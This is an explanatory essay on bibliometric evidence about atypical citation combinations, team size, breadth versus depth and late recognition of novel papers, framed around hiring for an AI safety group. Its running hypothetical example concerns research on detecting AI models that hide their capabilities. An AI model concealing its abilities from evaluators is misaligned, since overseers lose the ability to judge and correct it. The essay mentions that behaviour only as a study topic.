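# Interdisciplinary research, unusual combinations and breakthroughs: the evidence, and what it means for hiring in AI safety

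## What citation records can say about breadth and breakthroughs

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications and the citations between them. Researchers in this field have used tens of millions of papers and patents to study whether breakthroughs come from unusual mixtures of knowledge, teams of a certain size, people who cross between subjects, or people who stay in one. Their findings bear on hiring in AI safety, which is the work of finding out how AI systems could cause serious harm, through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and devising ways to prevent it. Suppose an AI safety group has money for one post and two good candidates. One has a deep record in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and has done little else. The other knows machine learning adequately and has published in several other fields. Which candidate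 is more likely to produce something important in AI safety?

Two theories, both from economics, give the group opposite advice.

### Recombination

Recombination theory holds that new ideas are new mixtures of old ones. The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave an early version in *The Theory of Economic Development*, where he defined development as carrying out "new combinations", by which he meant putting an economy's existing labour, materials and equipment to different uses. These combinations could be new goods, new methods of production, new markets, new sources of supply or new ways of organising an industry. He wrote that they usually come from outsiders, in new firms that start up beside the old ones. For example, the owners of stagecoaches did not generally build the railways.

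In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) applied Schumpeter's thought about firms to ideas. He likens research to the work of an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plant varieties. Researchers spend effort combining two old ideas, and sometimes this produces a useful new one, which can then be combined with others. His example, retold in the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, is Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of the bulb.

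The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs and 100 ideas make 4,950. A generalist, meaning a researcher whose past work spans several areas, has no more pairs to try than a specialist, whose past work lies mostly in one, if both know the same number of ideas. Someone who knows 100 ideas from one field and someone who knows 50 from each of two fields both have 4,950 pairs. But 2,500 of the generalist's pairs combine ideas from different fields, and fewer people are in a position to try those. Whether this is an advantage depends on why nobody has tried them, since some have been overlooked and others are worthless.

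Weitzman's conclusion also weakens the simple case for breadth. He argued that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn an abundance of possible ones into usable form. Somebody has to judge which combinations are worth the effort and then develop them, and that may well take deep knowledge of at least one of the ideas being combined.

### The burden of knowledge

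Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, also started from a growing stock of ideas but was more pessimistic about what one person can do with it. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly. Either response reduces what an individual can achieve alone, so innovators rely more on teams. Jones offered this as one reason why productivity growth did not speed up over the twentieth century, although the world put vastly more effort into research.

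Jones used a large data set of individual inventors. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. Inventors in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge also specialised more and teamed up more, but, to his surprise, their age at first invention differed little from that in other fields. One reading is that people who enter a deep field mostly learn a narrower range of material instead of studying for many more years.

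A separate study by Jones, *Age and Great Invention*, measures the delay. The average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produced their noted work rose by six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population of scientists could raise that average without any burden of knowledge, so Jones also estimated how productive innovators were at each stage of life. They became less productive in their early years, with no compensating rise in output beyond early middle age. The pattern followed changes in the age at which people finished their doctorates, as expected if the cause is the time spent learning.

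On this theory, the group should hire the machine learning specialist and get its breadth from colleagues. But the theory also leaves a place for the other candidate. WCAI's *burden of knowledge demands new kind of innovator* (2015), a public-radio piece featuring Jones, pointed out that a team of specialists also needs a generalist who knows enough to talk to each of them and see the whole. On both theories, then, someone must bring distant pieces of knowledge together. The theories differ on whether this is best done by one person or by several people working together.

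### References, journals and citations as substitutes

Nobody can directly observe which ideas went into a discovery, so bibliometric studies use a paper's reference list as a record of the knowledge behind it. If a paper cites work on the immune system alongside work on computer networks, researchers infer that its authors drew on both. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to 17.9 million papers. Its example of Newton shows how the method can mislead. He used his new calculus to work out his laws of gravitation, but presented them in the *Principia* with the accepted geometry of his day, because readers find unfamiliar ideas hard to absorb. A reference list shows how authors chose to present their work, which can look more conventional than the thinking behind it.

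The next step is to sort the cited works into fields. Any two particular papers rarely appear together in many reference lists, so counts of such pairs carry little information. Uzzi and colleagues therefore grouped the cited papers by journal, which gave them 15,613 journals and more than 122 million possible pairs. A journal is a reasonable label for a field because most journals keep to one subject. General journals are an exception, since a reference to *Nature* might be to a paper on black holes or on malaria. A pair of journals from different disciplines also isn't necessarily unusual. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of such pairs appeared together less often than chance would predict. Many fields have been closely linked for so long that citing both is routine.

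Researchers use citations as a proxy for importance, on the reasoning that scientists cite what they build on. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a "hit" if it was in the top 5% by citations received within eight years of publication, and many later studies use a similar threshold. But a citation shows only that a later author noticed a work and found a reason to mention it, so *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) treats citations as indicators of visibility. Visibility depends partly on how many people study a topic. A decisive result on a question that 50 people study cannot collect as many citations as a modest one on a question that 50,000 study, and parts of AI safety have been closer in size to the first group. Many studies correct for this by comparing a paper only with others from its own field and year, but a small topic within a large field is still at a disadvantage.

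A project that fails usually leaves no paper, so no citation measure can count it. An employer pays for those projects too. If unusual combinations fail more often than conventional ones, a record of published papers will make them look more successful than they are.

### Broad papers, broad people and broad teams

A paper, a researcher or a team can be broad, and each can be broad without the others. Suppose the safety group wants to detect AI models that hide what they can do. Ana has worked on neural networks for ten years. For one paper she reads about how doctors recognise patients who fake their symptoms, and she cites psychiatry journals alongside machine learning ones. The paper is broad, although Ana is a narrow researcher. Ben has published on insect behaviour, tax law and neural networks, so he is broad, but each of his papers cites only its own literature. Later Ana joins a psychiatrist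 and a statistician who have never worked outside their own subjects. Their team is broad although none of its members is, and the paper they write together may still cite hardly anything but machine learning.

A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. If broad papers do well, the group could hire Ana and encourage her to read widely. If broad people do well, it should consider Ben. If what matters is the team, the better hire depends on who already works there.

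*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured the three separately and found that they can also move in different directions. The study covered 47,959 articles from six fields, published between 2010 and 2025. From 2010 to 2022, the average team grew by about 37%. The topics of individual papers drew slightly closer together, by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the range of works that papers cited held steady or widened a little. The breadth of established researchers' earlier work hardly changed. It rose by an estimated 0.019, and the data are compatible with no rise at all. This pattern, in which teams grow while individuals stay about as broad as before, is roughly what Jones's theory predicts.

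Nee and colleagues went on to ask which kind of past record goes with highly cited work, using 959 researchers, each linked to one paper. They measured depth as the amount of recent work a researcher had already done in that paper's subfield. Greater depth, by one standard deviation, went with a citation score about 8% higher. The same step in breadth went with a score 2% higher, a figure that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also estimated typical scores for different profiles, on a scale where 1 is the average for comparable papers:

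| Past record | Shallow in the paper's subfield | Deep in the paper's subfield |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Broad | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Depth accounts for most of the difference, and breadth does no harm when a researcher already has depth. That favours the machine learning candidate, provided the job stays within machine learning. But the association was weaker when Nee and colleagues looked only at whether a paper reached the top tenth by citations, which is closer to what people mean by a breakthrough. The comparison is also between different people, who vary in much besides their depth.

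### Comparing researchers with themselves

If broad papers collect more citations than narrow ones, breadth may be the reason, or able, well-funded researchers may write more broad papers and would have been cited more anyway. A within-person comparison, which statisticians call author fixed effects, addresses the second possibility by comparing each researcher's broad papers with their own narrow ones. The researcher's talent, schooling and starting reputation are the same for both, so they cannot explain a difference in citations. The comparison does not remove the effects of things that change during a career. If a researcher wrote her broad paper just after moving to a richer laboratory, any citations gained from the extra money would be wrongly attributed to breadth.

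Trends in a whole field can differ sharply from trends among the people who work in it. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, found that the share of papers with only one author had fallen for decades, then stopped falling or began to rise after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The turn was sharpest in engineering, where the yearly trend shifted upwards by 2.5 percentage points. But the chance that an individual engineering author published a solo paper in a given year barely moved. The field's trend shifted largely because the mix of authors and publication venues changed. When Matsui kept only venues with a continuous record, the shift shrank to 0.65 points.

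The same caution applies to whether AI is reducing the burden of knowledge. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar literature or write code in a language its user never learned, which might help individuals work in more fields. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them biomedical, and found that the average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025. Scientists whose writing showed stronger signs of AI assistance published in more fields, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed, so a simple comparison of the two groups would wrongly attribute that earlier difference to AI. The gap widened afterwards, even when Zheng and colleagues controlled for stable differences between authors and for how much each one published.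 They do not present this as proof that AI caused the change. Nee and colleagues found a smaller rise in individual breadth after 2022, which became indistinguishable from zero when they counted only each person's last ten works. Some of the apparent broadening may therefore be due to people publishing more.

A scientist can work in more fields while doing a more specialised job on each paper. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examined author contribution statements from about 117,000 papers in *PLOS ONE*. It found that after ChatGPT's release, team members took on fewer kinds of task and overlapped less with their co-authors, mainly in teams whose members had never worked together before. Zheng and colleagues also found narrower roles. This evidence is about the tasks researchers do, so it does not settle whether the group should want someone who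 works in few fields.

Within-person comparisons remove the lasting differences between Ana and Ben, which are part of what the group is choosing between when it hires. If Ana's broad papers do better than her narrow ones, that is a reason to encourage her to read psychiatry once she has the job, but it is much weaker evidence that Ben would have been the better hire. To judge that, the group needs comparisons between people, preferably from a case where an outside event rewarded breadth or depth for reasons unrelated to anyone's talent.

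## Unusual journal pairings in highly cited papers

The best-known evidence linking breadth to breakthroughs compares papers, not people. Uzzi and colleagues calculated how unusual the pairs of journals cited in each paper were, then tested whether papers with unusual pairs were more likely to become highly cited. Papers that cited mostly very familiar pairs, along with some unusual ones, were the most likely to become highly cited.

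### From a reference list to a z-score

Uzzi and colleagues first counted how often papers cited each pair of journals together. They illustrate the method with a 1980 chemistry paper about making compounds found in cannabis. The paper cites 11 articles from journals in their database, which make 55 pairs, and each pair of articles counts as a pair of journals. Three of the articles appeared in *Tetrahedron*, an organic chemistry journal, and two in *Experientia*, which covered science more widely, so the paper adds six to the count for *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia*. Uzzi and colleagues repeated the count for every paper in the database and totalled each journal pair by year. In 1980 the total for *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* was 454.

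Whether 454 is a lot depends on how often scientists cite each journal. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* had a similar total, 469, but they received far more citations overall. Two heavily cited journals often appear in the same reference list by chance.

To find out how often each pair of journals would be cited together by chance, Uzzi and colleagues shuffled the citations by computer. Suppose one paper from 1980 cites a chemistry article from 1975, and another paper from 1980 cites an economics article from 1975. The program can swap the two references. It made such swaps throughout a network of 302 million citations, always between citations that matched in both the citing year and the cited year. Every paper therefore kept its number of references, and every cited article kept the number of citations it received in each year, but the swaps removed any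 connection between a paper's subject and the subjects it cited. The researchers made ten shuffled copies of the database and counted the journal pairs in each.

They then compared the real count with the shuffled ones:

*z* = (observed count − expected count) / *σ*

The expected count is the average over the ten copies, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies from copy to copy. *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* were paired 454 times, compared with about 256 expected by chance. This gives a z-score of 21.55, so the pair is conventional. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* have a z-score of −17.67, so that pair is atypical. The cannabis paper includes it because it also cites a study of the toxicity of a mould poison. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* are also an atypical pair, since they appeared together less often than the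 roughly 3,147 times expected by chance.

A journal pair can be common and still be atypical, if it appears less often than expected by chance. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017), a later chapter by the same four researchers, works through a 1995 paper on tropical cyclones. *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* appeared together 2,226 times that year, but the pair is atypical because about 3,779 appearances were expected. *Geographical Analysis* and the *Journal of Climate* appeared together only three times, and that pair counts as conventional, since the expected number was 2.2.

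A paper with 55 journal pairs has 55 z-scores, which Uzzi and colleagues summarised with two numbers. The first is the median, which describes the bulk of the pairs and measures conventionality. An average would have worked badly because a few scores are enormous. *Monthly Weather Review* paired with itself, for example, scores about 3,253. The second number is the 10th percentile, which describes the unusual end. If it is below zero, at least about a tenth of the pairs are atypical and the paper has tail novelty. Using the lowest score instead would have let a single stray pair determine whether a paper had tail novelty. The choice of exactly 10% isn't critical, since the main result also appeared at the 1st, 5th and 20th percentiles, though it disappeared beyond the 30th.

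A paper can reach this threshold with very few references from outside its field. Suppose Ana's paper on AI models that hide their abilities has 40 references, 37 from machine learning journals and three from psychiatry journals. If every pairing of psychiatry with machine learning is atypical, 111 of the 780 pairs are atypical, or 14%, and the paper has tail novelty. With only two psychiatry references, the share would be 9.7%, just below the threshold. The other pairs, nearly all within machine learning, would keep the median high.

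### Hit rates and shares of hits

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper highly conventional if its median z-score was in the upper half of all papers. Most papers in the lower half were also fairly conventional, since only 2.67% of all papers in the 1990s had a median below zero. The two measures together sort papers into four types. For papers published from 1990 to 2000, the table shows how often each type reached the top 5% by citations and what share of all hits it produced.

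| Type of paper | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conventionality and tail novelty | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| High conventionality only | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Tail novelty only | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Neither | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Uzzi and colleagues gave the shares of papers by bar colour in their chart, and the colour descriptions in their supplement match the order used here. The shares also pass two checks. The highly conventional types add up to about half of all papers, as they must when the dividing line is the median. Multiplying each share by its hit rate and adding the results gives 5.03 hits per 100 papers, very close to the 5% that defines a hit.

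The shares imply that 32.7% of papers had tail novelty, but the article's text gives 40.7% for the 1990s. The published hit rates fit the lower figure better, because with 40.7% they would average about 5.3 per 100.

Papers with the best mixture were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to become hits, but they were so rare that they accounted for only about one hit in eight. Conventional papers without tail novelty accounted for about half. Papers with tail novelty, conventional or not, made up a third of the literature and 40% of the hits, so they were only slightly over-represented. An AI safety group that funded only unusual combinations would turn away the kinds of work that account for most highly cited papers.

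A specialist probably writes conventional papers already, so the average paper is also the wrong comparison for her. Conventional papers produce 5.82 hits per 100, and papers with the best mixture produce 9.11. That is a worthwhile improvement if the unusual references cause it, but 91 of every 100 papers with the best mixture still fall short of the top 5%.

Uzzi and colleagues stressed the value of mixing novelty with convention, but their hit rates don't show that the two reinforce each other. Papers with neither high conventionality nor tail novelty produced 2.05 hits per 100. Papers with only high conventionality produced 3.77 more, and papers with only tail novelty produced 3.28 more. Adding both differences to 2.05 gives 9.10, and the observed rate for papers with both features was 9.11. Tail novelty is therefore associated with about the same gain whether or not the rest of the paper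 is highly conventional.

In a finer analysis, the researchers divided papers into 11 levels of conventionality and three team sizes. At every level and team size, papers with tail novelty were more likely to be hits. The chance of a hit rose with conventionality up to the 85th to 95th percentile and then fell. These comparisons controlled for differences between 243 subfields and used papers with at least ten references. The pattern remained when the researchers also controlled for the number of references, which could have affected the result because longer reference lists offer more chances for an unusual pairing and often go with more citations.

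None of this is a within-person comparison, so the higher hit rates may be due to abler authors and not to the unusual references.

### Why interdisciplinary pairs are often typical

The shuffling explains why only 40.1% of journal pairs from different disciplines were atypical. References are shuffled without regard to subject, but scientists mostly cite work in their own and neighbouring fields. Two journals from neighbouring fields therefore appear together far more often in real reference lists than in shuffled ones. For example, *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* belong to different disciplines in the database, but their z-score is 3,386.

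The percentage also covers only pairs of journals that somebody had cited together. Most of the 122 million possible pairs combine small, unrelated journals, and many of those pairs may never appear in any reference list. When two small journals are cited together even a few times, that number can easily exceed the expected count, which is close to zero.

Some interdisciplinary journal pairs are atypical, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Brain Research*, with a score of −121. About 8% to 9% of pairs within a discipline were also atypical in the 1990s. A study of atypical combinations is therefore weak evidence about interdisciplinary work in general. A candidate who combines statistics with machine learning is working across disciplines, but thousands of people already combine those two fields.

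### Discipline and journal effects

Boyack and Klavans replicated the study in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects* (2014), using a smaller set of papers from Scopus, a different citation database. Instead of shuffling citations, they calculated the expected counts with a formula based on what *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) describes as K50 statistics. They too found that highly cited papers were more likely to combine high conventionality with tail novelty, but that the scores depended strongly on discipline and on a small number of journals.

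*Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) reports that twenty journals accounted for 15.9% of all the pairings in Boyack and Klavans's replication. Three general journals, *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, accounted for 9.4% of the atypical ones. The method can count a pairing with a general journal as atypical even when the research stays within one field, as when a cyclone researcher cites a *Nature* article about the Pacific climate alongside *Monthly Weather Review*. Articles in the three journals also attract a lot of attention, so papers that cite them may simply be about popular topics.

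The original study's field controls address part of this criticism. Fields differ in how many citations a typical paper receives, so a field with both high citation counts and many atypical pairs could have produced the whole pattern. Uzzi and colleagues ruled that out by comparing papers within subfields. When they ranked the four types in each of the 243 subfields, the mixture that did best overall came first in 64.4% of them, compared with the 25% expected by chance. It came first or second in 86.3% and last in 10.1%. Boyack and Klavans pointed out that it did not come first in more than a third of subfields.

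The controls do not change the z-scores, which for every subfield were still based on shuffling citations across the whole of science. The regressions also did not account for which journals a paper cited, so they cannot separate the effect of an unusual idea from the effect of citing *Nature*.

Bradley and colleagues examined the shuffling using papers on immunology, metabolism and applied physics from 1985, 1995 and 2005, and showed that the original procedure was unrealistic. The 1985 applied physics papers contained one reference to genetics, but after a single shuffle across the whole database they contained 1,496. The researchers then swapped references only within each set of papers, which produced simulated reference lists much closer to the real ones. In immunology, this change alone switched 28.6% of journal pairs from conventional to atypical or the reverse.

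With the new scores, papers that combined high conventionality with tail novelty no longer did best in every field. Among 1995 papers in immunology and metabolism, conventional papers without tail novelty were the most likely to reach the top 1% by citations, and were as likely as the mixture to reach the top 10%. In applied physics that year, papers with tail novelty but low conventionality did best, with 12.3% reaching the top 10%, compared with 10.9% for the mixture. When Bradley and colleagues applied their method to all fields together, they found the original result again.

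This is a serious objection to the claim that one pattern holds in nearly every field, but it does not show that each field has a different pattern. In applied physics, the mixture came first in both 1985 and 2005. The results for the top 1% rest on small numbers, such as 183 of the 18,305 applied physics papers from 1995. The two ways of shuffling also measure different things. If immunologists regularly cite chemistry papers, a shuffle within immunology counts those references as normal for the field. Bradley and colleagues warned that a better fit does not make their model a good description of how scientists cite.

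The pattern has held up well across science as a whole, though the effect is smaller. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) applied the original method to almost 38 million papers from another database, Microsoft Academic Graph. For the 1990s, the four types had almost the same shares of papers as in the original study, and the best mixture again had the highest hit rate. That rate was 7.85 per 100, compared with 9.11 in the original study, which would reduce the mixture's share of hits from about one in eight to about one in ten. In the new data, the mixture's hit rate also fell over time, from 9.08 per 100 in the 1960s to 7.37 in the 2000s, still above the base rate of 5.

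Those results come from journal articles, and Ke and colleagues left out conference papers. This makes the results less useful to the safety group, because much machine learning research appears at conferences. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) used both kinds of paper from the open database OpenAlex and confirmed the main result. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to journals, but the study did not test machine learning separately.

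The original scores are still widely used. *SciSciNet*, a public collection of data about research, supplies them for 44 million papers, and *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) took its novelty scores from a newer version of the collection. Studies that use these scores share any fault in the shuffling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had measured novelty independently. Some researchers now use another measure. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) avoided the z-scores partly because their distribution is lopsided.

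### Teams and tail novelty

Uzzi and colleagues also compared papers by number of authors. Tail novelty appeared in 36.1% of papers with one author, 39.8% with two and 49.7% with three or more, while conventionality did not differ significantly. Teams added unusual journal pairs without relying less on familiar ones, as Jones's theory would predict if each specialist contributes the literature of a different field.

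The comparison pools all fields, so some of the gap may come from fields where both large teams and atypical pairs are common. It also counts authors without recording their expertise, so three machine learning researchers are treated the same as Ana working with a psychiatrist and a statistician.

*Creativity in scientific teams* (Lee, Walsh and Wang, 2014) combined a modified version of the journal-pair measure with a large survey of research projects, which gave better information about the people involved. The survey recorded how many fields and how many kinds of task each team covered, and how evenly its members were spread across them. Novelty rose with team size up to a point and then declined. Larger teams tended to cover more fields or divide the work into more kinds of task, which largely explained the relationship. Lee and colleagues suggest that very large teams lose some of the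 benefit because they find it harder to coordinate and agree.

The chance of writing a highly cited paper, by contrast, kept rising with team size, and variety had no direct effect on it once Lee and colleagues accounted for novelty. Uzzi and colleagues also found that larger teams had more highly cited papers at almost every mixture of conventionality and novelty. Something besides unusual combinations must therefore help large teams collect citations. They may do better work, or they may have more authors to publicise a paper and cite it later.

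If the safety group's staff all come from machine learning, hiring another machine learning specialist makes the group larger but adds little variety of fields. If the project lacks knowledge of how people fake symptoms, a psychiatrist who has never worked outside psychiatry could add more variety than Ben.

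## First-time combinations and their late recognition

Journal pairs that Uzzi and colleagues counted as atypical may already appear together in thousands of reference lists. In the working paper *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) applied a stricter test, looking for first-time combinations, which are pairs of journals that no earlier paper in their data had cited together. They published a revised version under the same title in 2017, with larger estimates of some effects. In both versions, papers with several distant first-time combinations were more likely than others to become very highly cited, but only after some years and mainly because of citations from other fields.

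### Scoring a new pair of journals

Wang and colleagues took research articles from all subjects published in 2001 and listed every pair of journals that each article cited. A pair was new if no earlier paper in their data, which began in 1980, had cited both journals. To leave out trivial cases, they ignored the less-cited half of all journals and required at least one other paper to cite the same pair within the next three years. Excluding new combinations that nobody reused could make novelty look more successful than it is, but the main results held without the reuse requirement.

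Some new pairs are more surprising than others. Two journals may never have shared a reference list and yet often appear alongside the same third journal. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each journal a co-citation profile, which lists how many papers in the previous three years cited it together with each other journal. They compared profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have no companions in common. A paper's score is

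novelty = Σ (1 − cos(*i*, *j*))

where the sum runs over all the new pairs of journals, *i* and *j*, in its reference list.

Suppose there are only three journals besides A and B. Papers have cited A alongside them 3, 0 and 5 times, and B alongside them 6, 2 and 3 times. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 33. Treating each set of counts as a vector and dividing 33 by the product of their lengths, √34 × 7, gives a cosine similarity of 0.81. A new pair of A and B would therefore add 0.19 to a paper's score, while a new pair of journals that had never been cited alongside the same journal would add 1.

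The working paper illustrates the method with a 2004 article by Denk and Horstmann, who put an automatic slicing device inside the chamber of an electron microscope. The microscope images the surface of a block of tissue, the slicer shaves off a thin layer, and the cycle repeats, which lets researchers trace connections between nerve cells in three dimensions. Both instruments already existed, but the combination was new. The article cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, and the journals in them shared so few companions that the article scored 8.99, just below the maximum of 9 for nine new pairs.

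All nine pairs join *Nature Materials* to a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. But part of the high score reflects the journal's age, because *Nature Materials* had begun publication only in 2002 and had had little time to be paired with other journals. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out new journals made no difference to their main results.

The published version has a more convincing example, in which the new pairs correspond to the idea that made the paper important. A 2001 paper showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme involved in switching genes off, which suggested that the drug might also work against cancer. Nine of the paper's 861 journal pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, and it scored 6.89.

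About 89% of the 2001 articles had no new pair and scored zero, and more than half of the rest had just one. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% for its field, and the median paper in this group had seven new pairs. About 96% of new pairs crossed disciplines, but fewer than 8% of all cross-disciplinary pairs were new. Ana's paper on AI models that hide their abilities would score only if it cited a psychiatry journal and a machine learning journal that no earlier paper had cited together. A paper that repeated the combination a few years later would score nothing for it.

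### Higher odds of success and of neglect

Wang and colleagues compared highly novel papers with papers with no new pair. They controlled for field, number of references, number of authors and whether the authors came from more than one country. The working paper counted citations over 14 years and the published version over 15.

| Highly novel papers compared with papers without a new pair | 2016 working paper | 2017 published version |
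|---|---|---|
| Odds of reaching the top 1% by citations | 39.8% higher | 57% higher |
| Odds of falling in the bottom tenth, not the middle 80% | 16.8% higher | 15% higher |
| Odds of reaching the top 1% by citations from other fields | 62.4% higher | 95% higher |
| Odds of reaching the top 1% by citations from the home field | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Impact factor of the journal | 18% lower | 17% lower |

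Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, odds 39.8% higher mean a chance of about 1.4%, and odds 57% higher mean about 1.6%. The extra year of citations explains only part of the difference between the two estimates, because the published version still gives odds about 52% higher for a 14-year window. The rest presumably comes from changes to the data.

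In the published version's raw figures, 3.14% of highly novel papers reached the top 1%, compared with 0.90% of papers without a new pair. Much of that gap disappears with the controls, and even without them about 97% of highly novel papers missed the top 1%.

Wang and colleagues describe novel research as high risk and high gain, but the extra risk in their data is modest. If an ordinary paper has a 10% chance of landing in the bottom tenth and a 10% chance of reaching the top tenth, the published odds imply that a novel paper has about an 11% chance of each. These figures leave out projects that never led to a paper.

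The gains came almost entirely from citations in other fields. When Wang and colleagues counted only citations from the home field, highly novel papers did no better than others. If Ana published her paper in a machine learning journal, for example, psychiatrists might cite it more than machine learning researchers would. This kind of novelty is therefore less useful to an employer that wants progress on one subject than to science as a whole.

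Highly novel papers may also contribute indirectly, by supplying ideas that other people turn into major results. Among papers with the same number of citations, highly novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by a later top-1% paper. But a citation alone doesn't show that the later paper depended on the earlier one.

### How long recognition takes

Highly novel papers were at first less likely to be in the top 1% than papers without a new pair. Counting the year of publication as the first, their odds were 27% lower after one year and 25% lower after two. After three years there was no clear difference. Their odds were 15% higher after four years, 43% higher after ten and 57% higher after fifteen. Papers with lower novelty scores took nine years to gain a clear advantage. Denk and Horstmann's article, published in 2004, did not enter the top 1% in biology until 2012.

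The delay has more than one cause. For the first seven years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited within their own field. They had an advantage in other fields from the third year, but papers of every kind are cited later outside their own field, so the advantage took time to show in total citations.

Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors than comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a year. Editors who want to raise it have a reason to reject papers that will take four years to attract many citations. Reviewers may also rate such papers lower, or authors may not submit them to leading journals. Publication in less prominent journals does not explain the whole delay, because novel papers in high-impact journals also gained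 citations slowly.

Wang and colleagues compared papers by different people, so the researchers who wrote novel papers may simply have been better. The timing partly answers this objection. Better papers should do well from the start, and worse ones should not overtake the rest later. Neither higher nor lower quality explains the whole pattern by itself, though a mixture of the two remains possible.

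For the safety group, the delay makes recent citation counts a poor guide to original work. If a candidate's most original paper came out in 2024, it will have had three calendar years to collect citations by the end of 2026. In Wang and colleagues' data, highly novel papers had caught up with the others at that point but had not yet pulled ahead. Young researchers are especially hard to judge because nearly all their work is recent. The delay may be shorter in machine learning, where researchers usually post papers online before formal publication, but we can't tell from data on articles published in 2001.

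In *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) looked for a similar delay using atypical journal pairs. They combined the z-scores of Uzzi and colleagues with the disruption index, a score from −1 to 1 that is high when later papers cite a work without citing what it built on. They called a paper highly atypical if its median journal pair was atypical, which was true of 2.3% of papers. Of these, 61% had disruptive scores, compared with 36% of conventional papers. The papers most likely to disrupt therefore differ from those most likely to become hits, which mix unusual pairs with mostly familiar ones.

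Disruption scores typically took about ten years to settle. The score for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8 in the first decade and reached 0.96 by 2018. The score for David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA fell to −0.45 within five years and hardly changed afterwards. Both discoveries won Nobel Prizes. Lin and colleagues present Watson and Crick's paper as the atypical one, but its median z-score of 4.8 falls outside their definition of highly atypical.

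This is weaker evidence of late recognition than Wang and colleagues' results. Some of the slow rise may come from how the disruption index is calculated, because the older a paper's sources are, the less likely later authors are to cite them as well. Lin and colleagues also used a more direct measure, the sleeping beauty index, which is high for papers that get few citations at first and a burst of them later. Its correlation with atypicality was only 0.08. Atypical papers are recognised later on average, but a paper's z-scores barely help predict whether it will be.

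### Testing the two measures

All these results depend on the assumption that unusual pairs of journals are a sign of new ideas. *New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption for both measures on 230,854 physics articles published between 1985 and 2005. It used the subject codes that physicists assign to their own papers, which identify topics more precisely than journals do.

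They first shuffled the citations, much as Uzzi and colleagues had done. If a measure reflects what papers are about, shuffling should change its scores greatly. They measured the change as the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and shuffled scores, which can range from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.83 for atypical pairs and only 0.09 for first-time pairs.

That comparison is a little unfair to the first-time measure. Only 12% of real papers and 21% of shuffled ones had a new pair, and the rest scored zero, so the gap could not have exceeded 0.21. A more damaging result is that first-time scores had much the same relationship with citations whether they came from real or shuffled references. The relationship may therefore have little to do with which subjects a paper combined. However, Fontana and colleagues could run this test only on articles from 2005, and the estimates are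 imprecise.

Next they checked 61 articles linked to Nobel Prizes or listed as milestones by the American Physical Society. These articles did not score significantly higher than the rest on either measure. The average atypicality score was 0.62 in both groups, and 44 of the 61 had no first-time pair. The other 17 (28%) had at least one, compared with 12% of ordinary articles, but the records used for many of the older papers covered fewer than 20 years, which makes pairs look newer than they are.

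The articles that both measures missed included those on giant magnetoresistance, whose discovery led to smaller hard disks with more storage and won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics. This is a demanding test, because a paper can report a startling result while citing a familiar set of sources. Wang and colleagues accept that breakthroughs can also come from a new observation or a new instrument. Even so, the result means that neither measure is suitable for finding breakthroughs.

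Fontana and colleagues also found that the atypicality score was hard to tell apart from interdisciplinarity. Its correlation with disparity, the average distance between the fields a paper cites, was 0.91. Part of this overlap arises because they used the same formula for closeness in both measures, although they report similar results with closeness based on shuffling. The finding is compatible with many interdisciplinary journal pairs being ordinary, because disparity is low for fields that scientists routinely cite together. When the researchers ranked the subfields of physics by first-time score and by interdisciplinarity, the two had much less in common.

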